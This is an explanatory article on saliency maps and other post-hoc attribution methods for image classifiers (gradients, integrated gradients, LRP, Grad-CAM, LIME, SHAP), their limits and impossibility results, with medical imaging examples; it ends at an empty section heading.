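# Saliency maps and other post-hoc explanations, and why they often fail to show what an image model uses

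## What a saliency map is and what it is asked to show

A saliency map is a heat map of a picture, meant to show which parts influenced the decision of an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories. The map is bright where the method found a lot of influence and dark where it found little. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists widely believe is almost impossible. The networks were very accurate. The team computed saliency maps to see how the networks did it, but found no region of the images that consistently informed the predictions.

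That result may be specific to race, or it may reflect a general weakness of saliency maps. To tell which, we need to know what the maps measure, which requires some background on classifiers.

### From pixels to a class score

A computer stores a greyscale picture as a grid of numbers, one per pixel, commonly running from 0 for black to 255 for white. A colour picture is three such grids, for red, green and blue. An image classifier is a function that takes in these numbers and gives out one number for each category, or class. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) writes this function as S from R^d to R^C, where d is the count of numbers in the picture and C is the number of classes. The number for class c, S_c, is the class score, also called a logit. A last step turns the scores into probabilities: P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k). Saliency methods usually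 work from the score, because the probability of "melanoma" can rise only because something in the picture lowered the score for "harmless mole".

The usual classifier in this field is a convolutional neural network. It slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture and computes how well the pixels at each position match the filter. Each filter produces a feature map, a new grid with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. Filters in the first layer tend to respond to edges and blobs. Later layers apply their filters to the feature maps of earlier layers, so they respond to more complicated patterns. Between layers, the network shrinks the maps by pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window and roughly halves the map's height and width each time. A final prediction layer multiplies the remaining features by weights and adds them up to get the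 class scores.

Pooling discards information about position, sometimes nearly all of it. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, trained a small convolutional network to tell plus signs from circles, using only shapes near the middle of the image, and then tested it on shapes in the corners. It classified all of these correctly, while a network without convolutions classified 73% correctly. The convolutional network pooled each of its last feature maps down to a single number. Its score therefore depended on which patterns appeared in the image and not on where they appeared, although a heat map of such a network still highlights locations.

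A network learns its filters in training, which starts from random weights and adjusts them over many passes through a set of labelled pictures to reduce the errors. A large network can memorise those pictures, so researchers judge it on test data, pictures they kept out of training. For a yes-or-no question, the usual measure in medicine is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The race models, classifiers that predict self-reported race from a scan, reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays.

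Good test results do not rule out a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection with the task. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, gives the example of models that detect a collapsed lung by the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. If the test images come from the same hospitals as the training images, the drains appear in both, and the AUC stays high. Experimenters sometimes add a shortcut, called a planted cue, to training images so that they know what the model uses.

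Much of this field relies on the gradient of a class score, which is a list with one entry per pixel. Each entry is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes very slightly. If a picture had two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and the score were 3x₁ + 0.5x₂, the gradient would be (3, 0.5) for every picture. A deep network is not linear, so its gradient differs from picture to picture and is accurate only for small changes to that picture. One backward pass through the network computes every entry, so the gradient takes little compute to obtain.

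### Why people want the maps

A saliency map is a post-hoc explanation, meaning an account of a model's decision produced after training, without changing the model. The alternative is to build a model whose workings people can follow from the start, such as a short list of rules. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, caution that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" still needs to be checked. Many of the tools used in radiology are already black boxes, so post-hoc methods dominate there, and saliency maps are the most common.

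An attribution method scores each input pixel or region by its importance to one output of the model, and a saliency map is a picture of those scores. Some attribution methods start from the gradient. Others use occlusion, which means covering part of the image and seeing how the output changes. Several need a baseline, which is a reference image (often all black) that stands for "no information".

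Developers want maps for debugging, since a classifier that is right for the wrong reason will fail on the next hospital's patients. Doctors want help judging whether to trust a prediction. The radiologists' review compares a bare prediction to a pathology report that reads only "malignant, confidence: 94%", which few clinicians would act on. Some clinics already use heat maps for quality assurance when a program reads their chest X-rays, according to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. Regulators also have an interest in explanations, and a hospital checking for bias may need to know whether a disease model uses a patient's race. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reviewed these hopes in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* and argued that thorough validation of the models would serve patients better.

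These purposes require different information. If a model relies on a hospital's text tag in the corner of an X-ray, a map that highlights the corner is enough to reveal it, because nothing else is there. But highlighting on the chest is close to useless for finding out whether a model uses race.

### Three questions, one heat map

People tend to take a single heat map as the answer to three questions. Which small pixel changes would affect the score? Where in this image is the evidence? Which property, such as colour, texture or shape, does the model rely on across many images?

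The slide from reading gradient maps as showing what affects a score to reading them as showing where the object is goes back to the paper that introduced them for deep image classifiers. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) describes the gradient as showing which pixels need the least change to affect the class score the most. The next sentence adds that one can expect such pixels to lie on the object. This was reasonable, and the maps had some success in locating objects in photographs. But it is an expectation about typical pictures, and nothing in the definition of a gradient guarantees it.

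A skin classifier's melanoma score might rise with the darkness of a lesion up to a point and then level off. On a very dark lesion, making one pixel slightly lighter doesn't change the score, so the gradient there is zero. The gradient map is then blank over the lesion, even though the lesion is the evidence for the score and painting it over with plain skin would lower the score. A patch of bare skin may also have a large gradient, because adding a brown dot there would raise the score.

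A saliency map can locate the right region without showing which property of that region the model uses. With a better method, the dermatologist might get a map that highlights only the lesion. But the map would look much the same if the model relied on the lesion's ragged border, size or surface texture, and she will probably assume that it relies on whatever she would have used herself. She could find out by changing the image. If she moves the lesion, the highlighted area moves with it but the score stays the same. If she instead repaints the lesion a lighter brown without moving it, the score falls, which shows that the model relies on colour.

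Real skin classifiers behave rather like this one. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, audited five, including two smartphone apps. For each classifier, they trained a generative model to redraw skin images in two versions, one that the classifier would call benign and one it would call malignant. Two dermatologists then wrote down how the versions differed, without knowing which was which. Darker pigment was the most frequent difference for every classifier and appeared in most pairs. The colour balance of the whole image also mattered to some of the classifiers, and a saliency map can't highlight colour balance because it has no location. The dermatologists' counts measure influence only roughly, since they depend on what the generative model redraws well and what dermatologists notice, but they are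 counts of specific properties, which a saliency map does not identify.

The gap is just as wide with ordinary photographs. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) show a heat map for a picture of a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker. The head stands out, above all the black eye and a red stripe, but the map doesn't show whether the stripe's colour or its shape mattered. Their maps also highlighted the head or upper body for almost any bird. When they split the map up by the network's internal features, the most relevant feature for that prediction was the dotted texture of the plumage, mostly on the torso. They named the features themselves from sample images, so the label "dots" is partly their interpretation, but the plain heat map would have given a viewer little reason to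 guess that this texture mattered most.

It is also unclear whether a map should explain a label on its own or against a particular alternative. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" Fur texture may be a good answer to the second question but have little to do with why the model labels the animal a dog at all. The paper finds no consensus on what saliency maps are for, which is a little surprising after more than a decade of new methods. This makes disputes over whether the maps "work" hard to settle.

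### Use, faithfulness and plausibility

Based on the repainted lesion example, we can say that a model uses a feature if changing only that feature changes the model's output. A text tag can easily be erased without changing anything else, but it is hard to change only something like age, because it shows in the bones, heart and lungs together.

A network's internal features may also carry information that its prediction layer ignores, as Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) stress in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. Suppose a network ends in two features, x₁ and x₂, its disease score is x₁ + x₂, and x₁ − x₂ tracks the patient's race. Anyone with access to both features can work out race from them. But raising x₁ and lowering x₂ by the same amount changes the race signal without changing the disease score, so the model encodes race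 but does not use it. A heat map may not reveal this, because if the two features depend on separate pixels, a gradient map that ignores signs, such as Simonyan and colleagues', is identical for the disease score and the race signal.

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, and plausible if it looks right to a person. It can be one without the other. Suppose a model uses the chest drain to make its prediction. A map that highlights the drain is faithful, even though a radiologist will find it absurd. A map that highlights the lung instead is plausible but wrong, which is the worse error because nobody can tell it from a good map by eye. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes that explanation for the model's reasoning.

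An explanation can help people make better decisions even if it is not faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers that come with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights show nothing about how the model reached its answers. For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. People cannot say what the correct explanation is, since "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary".

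They also doubt that a strict yes or no is useful. An explanation simplifies the model, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it is wrong. They argue that it is better to ask how faithful a method is for a given model or kind of input, and whether that is enough for the purpose. For saliency maps, one also has to specify what the map is meant to measure. A correctly computed gradient map is entirely faithful about which small pixel changes would move the score, but it may still mislead a radiologist who thinks it shows where the disease is.

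## How the main methods compute a map

Most attribution methods began as attempts to fix the plain gradient map, which is noisy and can be blank over the part of the image the score depends on. Each fix also changed the quantity being mapped, so two methods can give quite different maps for the same prediction even when both are calculated correctly.

### The plain gradient

Simonyan and colleagues justified the gradient map in 2013 by starting from a linear model. If the class score were S_c(x) = w·x + b, the size of each weight in w would show how much its pixel matters. For a deep network, they approximated the score near a particular picture x₀ with a linear function, whose weights are the gradient w = ∂S_c/∂x at x₀. For a colour picture, the gradient has three values per pixel, so they used the largest absolute value as the pixel's saliency.

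Simonyan and colleagues tried the maps in a 2013 contest for locating objects in photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Their entry had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which is respectable for a network trained only on labels, without marked locations. They expected a map to cover only the most distinctive part of an object, so to outline the whole object they used the map's brightest pixels as a seed and had a colour-segmentation program fill in the rest.

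### Different rules for the backward pass

Deconvolution and guided backpropagation use the same backward pass that computes the gradient, except at each ReLU (rectified linear unit). Most convolutional networks apply this function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), to the output of every filter, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. In the ordinary gradient computation, a ReLU passes the signal back if its input was positive and blocks it otherwise.

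Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to see which patterns activate the feature maps inside a network. They kept a single value in one layer, set the others to zero and ran the network in reverse, a method called deconvolution. To undo pooling, they put each value back where the largest value in its window had been. They also applied the ReLU to the backward signal, which removes its negative values regardless of the ReLU's input in the forward pass. Simonyan and colleagues pointed out that, apart from the ReLU step, deconvolution amounts to computing a gradient.

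Deconvolution relies on the positions recorded during pooling. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) described a network without pooling layers, and there deconvolution gave no sharp, recognisable images for the higher layers. The paper's remedy was guided backpropagation, which blocks the signal if either the ReLU's input or the signal itself is negative. The rules differ as follows:

| Input to the ReLU | Signal from above | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
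|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation gives very clean outlines, but the result is not a true gradient, as *Striving for Simplicity* acknowledges, so a value in the map doesn't measure how fast the score changes with that pixel. The maps also hardly depend on the class. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found that the maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" were nearly identical for a photograph of a cat and a dog. Later proofs and tests suggest that such maps depend little on what the network has learned.

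### Saturation and integrated gradients

A gradient measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel, not how much each pixel contributes to it. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 10 in the earlier score 3x₁ + 0.5x₂, the gradient (3, 0.5) ranks x₁ first, but x₁ adds only 3 to the score while x₂ adds 5. Multiplying each gradient entry by its pixel's value gives these contributions. In a deep network, this product, called gradient times input, estimates how much the score would fall if the pixel went to zero. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) reported in *Not Just A Black Box* that it substantially improved the maps.

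*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) cautions that when the gradient is multiplied by the pixel values, some of the map's added sharpness may come from the picture itself. A black-and-white edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the product even if the gradient has none. If black is 0, a black pixel always scores 0, so the map never highlights a black ball on a white background.

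Gradient times input also fails to solve saturation, the levelling-off that left the gradient map blank over the dark lesion. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a minimal example with a single input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, and gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0. Yet the output is 1 where it would have been 0 at x = 0, and x is the only input there is. (Adebayo and colleagues list gradient times input as a remedy for saturation, but it cannot help where the gradient is exactly zero.)

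Their solution, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the picture x:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here F is the model's output and i indexes the pixels. With a black baseline, the image goes from black at α = 0 to full brightness at α = 1. In the example, the baseline is 0 and x = 2, so the point on the line is 2α. The gradient there is 1 while 2α is below 1, which is the first half of the line, and 0 after that. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying it by (2 − 0) gives 1, the whole change in the output.

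This agreement holds because integrated gradients satisfy completeness, which means that the attributions of all pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′), the output for the picture minus the output for the baseline. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to check that the attributions still add up to this difference, and to add points if they don't.

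Completeness fixes only the total, and the path from the baseline to the picture need not be straight. It could, for instance, brighten the left half before the right half. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that every such path method keeps completeness but may treat interchangeable pixels unequally. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the only path that always treats such pixels alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it supplies sets of axioms that do single out integrated gradients. Those axioms are a reason to prefer the straight line only for users who want a method that satisfies them.

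The baseline matters at least as much as the path. Sundararajan and colleagues want it to have a score near zero and to contain no signal. A low score alone is not enough, because one could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its "elephant" score is zero, and the attributions would then partly describe the microscope. A black image and an image of random noise both meet the two conditions. Sundararajan and colleagues lean towards black because it may give cleaner edges. One can also use many random baselines, in which case the attributions add up to the output minus the baselines' average output (*Integrated Gradient Correlation*, 2024).

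With a black baseline, dark areas of an X-ray tend to get little credit whatever the model does with them, because the factor (x_i − x′_i) is zero for a black pixel and small for a dark one. Yet radiologists identify a collapsed lung by looking for the band of air around it, which appears dark on a chest X-ray. A white baseline would instead play down bright areas such as bone and metal.

### Passing relevance back through the layers

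Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also divides the output among the pixels, but without using a path. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) treat the output as the total relevance. They then divide each unit's relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what those units contributed, and repeat this until they reach the pixels. If z_ij is unit i's contribution to unit j, z_j is the sum of all contributions to j, and R_j is j's relevance, then unit i receives (z_ij / z_j) × R_j from j. For example, if two units contribute 3 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 8, they receive 6 and 2.

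The rule produces very large shares when contributions nearly cancel. If the contributions are 3 and −2.9 and the relevance to distribute is 1, the sum is 0.1 and the shares are 30 and −29. Bach and colleagues offer two ways to limit the shares. One adds a small number ε to the sum, or subtracts it if the sum is negative. With ε = 0.9, the shares become 3 and −2.9, which add up to only 0.1, so most of the relevance is lost. The other splits positive and negative contributions into separate pools with weights α and β, where α + β = 1. With α = 2 and β = −1, the shares are 2 and −1.

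These answers for one unit are very different, and the analyst chooses between them. Bach and colleagues describe LRP as a set of constraints that several algorithms can satisfy. Users also mix the rules. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses the ε rule with ε = 1 for the final classification layer and the αβ rule for the convolutional layers.

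Shrikumar and colleagues proved that in a ReLU network, the basic LRP rule also gives exactly gradient times input if the constant terms are counted among the contributions. It therefore assigns zero to x in the saturation example, although Smilkov and colleagues list LRP among the methods that try to deal with saturation. Shrikumar and colleagues' own method, DeepLIFT, handles the example by comparing each unit's value with its value for a reference picture and passing these differences back. As *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) explains, a difference can be large where the gradient is zero. DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass, so it takes much less computation than integrated gradients.

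Sundararajan and colleagues object that the attributions from LRP and DeepLIFT depend on how a network is wired. They built two small networks that give the same output for every possible input, and each method produced different attributions for the two networks. This may not matter to someone who wants to trace the internal calculation. But two networks that always give the same output use the same features, so a map of those features should be the same for both.

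### Averaging out the noise

Gradient maps of photographs are full of scattered bright pixels. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that this is because the gradient fluctuates sharply between pictures that look the same. They tracked the gradient at one pixel while changing a picture very slightly. It changed a great deal, even though the network classified every version correctly and people couldn't tell the last version from the first.

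Their method, SmoothGrad, makes n copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, and averages the gradient maps:

M̂_c(x) = (1/n) Σ M_c(x + noise), where M_c is the ordinary gradient map for class c

Noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked best, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. The same averaging works with the other gradient methods.

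The evidence that SmoothGrad improves the maps is that they look better. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and found the smoothed maps consistently more coherent than plain gradients or integrated gradients. They had no ground truth to compare with, and they allow that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, in which case SmoothGrad hides pixels that matter. The fluctuating gradient is a decent reason to doubt that, but it is only one example. Adding noise can also push a nearly white pixel above the maximum value, so some of the noisy copies are not valid images. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes much of the remaining noise to these copies and estimates their share to be as high as 12.6%.

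### Grad-CAM and its coarse grid

Selvaraju and colleagues wanted maps that differ between the cat and the dog. An earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM), could do this, but only for networks in which a simple average over each feature map leads straight to the class scores. Other networks needed rebuilding and retraining, and lost some accuracy. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) works on nearly any convolutional network as it stands. It takes the feature maps A¹, A², … of the last convolutional layer and proceeds as follows:

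1. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every value in every feature map.
2. Average these gradients over each feature map k. The result, α_k, is the weight of that feature map.
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add them all up.
4. Replace negative values with 0, so that L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k).
5. Enlarge the result to the size of the picture.

Suppose there are only two feature maps, each a 2 × 2 grid. One has a 4 in the top left corner and a weight of 0.5, and the other has a 2 in the bottom right corner and a weight of −1. All other values are 0. The weighted sum is 2 in the top left and −2 in the bottom right, and after step 4 only the 2 remains. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative part because it probably belongs to other objects, and they found that keeping it made the maps worse for locating the right object. Without the negative part, a Grad-CAM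 map never shows evidence against a class.

In the networks that CAM was made for, the weighted sum before step 4 divides the class score exactly among the positions of the grid, because its average over all positions equals the score, up to a constant factor and a constant term. In other networks, averaging the gradients is an approximation. If a feature raises the score in one place and lowers it in another, its average weight can be near zero even though the model relies on it.

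The grid is very coarse. Selvaraju and colleagues worked with 14 × 14 cells. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, two networks common in medical imaging, end in 7 × 7 cells for a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, which gives 49 numbers for 50,176 pixels. Each of these cells covers 32 × 32 pixels, or 5 × 5 centimetres if the picture shows 35 centimetres of a patient's chest. A small nodule, the rib in front of it and the edge of the heart can all fall into one cell. Enlarging the grid blends neighbouring cells into smooth blobs, which look like measured outlines but contain no information beyond the 49 numbers. Each number also depends on pixels well outside its cell, because every layer of filters takes in neighbouring positions.

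To recover the detail, Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged map by a guided backpropagation map. On the "tiger cat" it highlights the stripes, ears and eyes. All the fine detail comes from guided backpropagation, so it is no more reliable than that method.

### Methods that only query the model

Occlusion, LIME and SHAP change the picture, run the model again and compare the outputs. They need no gradients, so they work on any classifier, including one that a company offers only as an online service.

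Zeiler and Fergus introduced occlusion for deep image classifiers in the same paper as deconvolution. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top prediction became "tennis ball". This is close to a direct test of whether the model uses the covered region. But the probability may also fall because the training images contained no grey squares. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) therefore uses a generative model to fill the region with a plausible background. Occlusion can also miss duplicated evidence. If either of two chest drains is enough for the model's prediction, covering one of them does not change the score.

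LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) partly avoids this by covering many regions at once. The method, described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), first divides the picture into superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It then greys out random sets of superpixels, records the model's output f(z) for each altered picture z, and fits a linear model g that predicts the output from which superpixels are present. The fit minimises Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))², where z′ lists the superpixels that are present and π(z) gives more weight to pictures close to the original. The coefficients of g are the attributions. The 2019 paper on generative models ran LIME with its default settings of 50 superpixels and 1,000 altered pictures. In 2016, explaining one prediction of a large image network with LIME took around 10 minutes.

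Superpixels limit what LIME can find. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no set of present or absent superpixels can explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". LIME's explanations also depend on how a program divides the image into superpixels, and *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) compares several ways of dividing scanned documents.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat regions of the picture as the players and the model's output as the payout. Say the output is 0.1 with both of two regions hidden, 0.5 with only A visible, 0.3 with only B visible and 0.9 with both. Revealing A adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes after B, so A gets the average, 0.5. B adds 0.2 or 0.4 and gets 0.3.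 Together they account for the full rise of 0.8. For M regions, the formula is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

where S runs over all sets of regions without i, and |S| is the number of regions in S. Fifty regions have about 10¹⁵ subsets, so programs work from a sample. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP does this with LIME's regression, using weights that make its solution equal the Shapley values.

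They also proved that only these values have all three of the following properties: the attributions account for the output exactly, absent features get zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when a change to the model makes the feature contribute more. But the proof assumes some way to represent a hidden region, and there is no neutral one. Lundberg and Lee define the output for a partly hidden picture as the average output given the visible part. That average is hard to compute, so in practice they fill the gaps as if the hidden pixels were independent of the visible ones. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are closely related, so the model is run on pictures unlike any in its training data.

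Two methods can also satisfy completeness and still divide the credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and inputs of x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, because only x₁ limits the result. Shapley values give each input ½, because the output stays at 0 unless both inputs increase. Both attributions add up to 1, as completeness requires, and Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one is "somewhat subjective".

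### From numbers to a picture

Every method produces a grid of numbers, which someone has to convert into colours. How they convert it can change a viewer's impression as much as the choice of method.

For a colour image, gradient methods give three numbers per pixel, which are then combined into one. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value, while Shrikumar and colleagues added the numbers up. If the numbers are +4 for red, −4 for green and 0 for blue, the first rule gives 4 and the second gives 0.

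A related problem is whether to keep the sign of each value in the map. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for ImageNet. A ball may be light on a dark background or dark on a light one, so knowing whether brighter pixels raise or lower the "ball" score does little to locate the ball. The sign is informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black in the standard collection, and it can be informative in medicine too. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease and coloured positive values green and negative ones red. The rims of the lesions came out green and their interiors red, whereas absolute values would have merged them into one bright spot. Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion.

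A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest. If the colour scale stretches to include them, the map may be almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap values at the 99th percentile, which gives the top 500 or so pixels in a 224 × 224 image the same brightness. This makes the map readable but hides how much those pixels stand out.

Programs also tend to rescale each map separately. Bach and colleagues, for example, divide some of their maps by the largest absolute value. Rescaling makes a map that peaked at 0.001 look as intense as one that peaked at 0.9, and it gives nearly every map a bright spot, whether or not any single place mattered much. The values also no longer add up to the total that completeness guarantees. I think rescaling is the most misleading of the usual choices for a doctor comparing two patients' maps, because the picture doesn't show that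 it was done.

Colour scales are not standard. In one figure of Selvaraju and colleagues' paper, red marks the evidence for a class in the Grad-CAM panels and blue marks it in the occlusion panels. Many programs lay the heat map over the picture. Sundararajan and colleagues instead dimmed or brightened the photograph itself according to the attributions. The result looks like a neat cut-out of the object partly because the object is already in the photograph.

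Finally, someone has to choose which class the map explains. Simonyan and colleagues showed maps for the highest-scoring class. Smilkov and colleagues also subtracted one class's map from another's, which comes closer to explaining why the model preferred a husky to a shih-tzu. Many medical classifiers have a single score for "disease", so the gradient for "no disease" is the same gradient with its signs reversed. If the method takes absolute values, the two maps are identical. With Grad-CAM, they have no highlighted cell in common, because reversing the signs makes step 4 keep only the cells it would otherwise have removed.

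### Vision transformers and current use

Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers. They cut the picture into square patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, a step called attention mixes information among all the tokens. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP work on these models without changes because they only need the model's outputs. The plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad also do, because one can compute the gradient of a transformer's score just as for other networks.

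Grad-CAM and LRP need adapting for transformers. For Grad-CAM, the user arranges the tokens in a grid by the position of their patches, 14 × 14 for a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, and treats each position in the tokens' lists of numbers as a feature map. The link between a cell and a place in the picture is weaker than in a convolutional network, because attention can bring in information from the opposite corner in the first layer. Many transformers compute the class scores from one extra token that belongs to no patch. The patch tokens that leave the last layer then have no effect on the scores and their gradients are zero, so the user has to apply Grad-CAM to an earlier layer. LRP needs new rules for attention because attention multiplies values computed from the picture by each other, while a convolution multiplies them by fixed weights.

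Some people display the attention weights themselves as a heat map. Sundararajan and colleagues warned against this for language models in 2017, because attention is only one of several ways an input can affect the output. The same is true of vision transformers, where each token also carries its own content past the attention step.

The methods of 2013 to 2017 are still the usual ones. *Towards Visually Explaining Statistical Tests with Applications in Biomedical Imaging* (Javanbakhat, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) lists gradient times input, integrated gradients, LRP and perturbation methods (citing SHAP) as standard tools. Birchfield's 2026 textbook teaches the plain gradient and Grad-CAM. Such mentions are only a rough guide to what people use, but both suggest that no newer method has displaced the older ones. Javanbakhat and colleagues also apply the Grad-CAM formula to a statistic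 that measures the difference between two groups of patients, instead of to a class score. This maps which regions of a brain scan or retinal photograph contribute to that difference.

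## Mathematical results on what a map can tell

Attribution methods are formulas, so researchers can prove some of their limits without training a network. Most of these proofs construct a model for which the map is misleading. This shows that a map alone cannot guarantee a conclusion about a model, but not how often trained classifiers behave like the constructed model.

### One attribution, any slope

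Suppose an image has a single pixel whose brightness t runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and consider two possible model scores, f(t) = t and g(t) = 3t − 2t². The pixel is white and the baseline is black. Both scores are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the picture, so every method that satisfies completeness must give the pixel an attribution of 1 for either score. But at t = 1 the slope of f is 1 and the slope of g, which is 3 − 4t, is −1, so darkening the pixel slightly lowers f and raises g.

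The function t + c·t(1 − t), which is g when c = 2, runs from 0 to 1 for every value of c, because the added term is zero at both ends. Its attribution is therefore always 1, but its slope at t = 1 is 1 − c, which can be any number. The attribution can also have the wrong sign, as with 5t² − 9t, which gets −4 although its slope at t = 1 is positive. The function 4t(1 − t) gets 0, although changing the pixel from white to mid-grey raises the score from 0 to 1. If that pixel belonged to a hospital's text tag, a map made with integrated gradients would be blank there, even though the model uses the tag.

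*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is linear if its attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of its attributions for each. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem assumes that the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition neural networks easily meet, and that the baseline lies some distance from the images the user is asking about.

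The proof allows the model any behavior near the picture, then changes the model between that region and the baseline to give the attribution any chosen value. This works one pixel at a time because of linearity. If the score is a sum of separate curves, one per pixel, each pixel's attribution depends only on its own curve.

A user who has only the attribution to tell her whether brightening a pixel would raise the score must treat f and g alike, since the attribution is 1 for both. If she answers "yes" with probability p, she is right about f with probability p and right about g with probability 1 − p, which is no better than flipping a biased coin. Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to three common uses of attributions: predicting how a model responds to small changes, finding spurious features, and telling people what to change to get a different decision.

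The plain gradient escapes the theorem because it is the slope, so it gives 1 for f and −1 for g. But it is reliable only for tiny changes. As the pixel gets darker, g climbs to 1.125 at t = 0.75, is back at 1 by t = 0.5 and ends at 0. Someone who used the gradient to predict the effect of blacking out the pixel would get the direction wrong. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, point out that a gradient predicts larger changes only if the model is close to linear over that range, and that standard training gives a model no incentive to be. (They work at Guide Labs, a company that builds models meant to be interpretable by design, so they have a stake in the failings of post-hoc methods.)

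Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model again on changed inputs. In the example, one extra run at t = 0.9 is enough to tell f and g apart, since f falls to 0.9 and g rises to 1.08. A real picture can change in too many ways to test them all, so the user first has to decide which change she cares about.

The attribution of 1 was calculated correctly, since the score did rise by exactly 1 from the black picture. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the known failures of attribution methods as cases of using a method for a question it was not designed to answer, and recommends that papers report choices such as the baseline. This is a fair defence of the formulas, but it is less help to a radiologist, who sees a coloured patch and will probably not ask which baseline was used.

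For some models, no set of attributions to individual regions can add up to the effect of covering every combination of regions. Suppose a score is 1 if two regions are both visible and 0 otherwise. Covering either region lowers the score by 1, so each would need an attribution of 1. But covering both also lowers the score by only 1, while the attributions add up to 2. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves an impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues rely on more complicated functions with many linear pieces. *Sum-of-Parts* proposes giving attributions to groups of features, so in the example the pair would get 1 and neither region would get anything by itself.

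### Rules that redraw the picture

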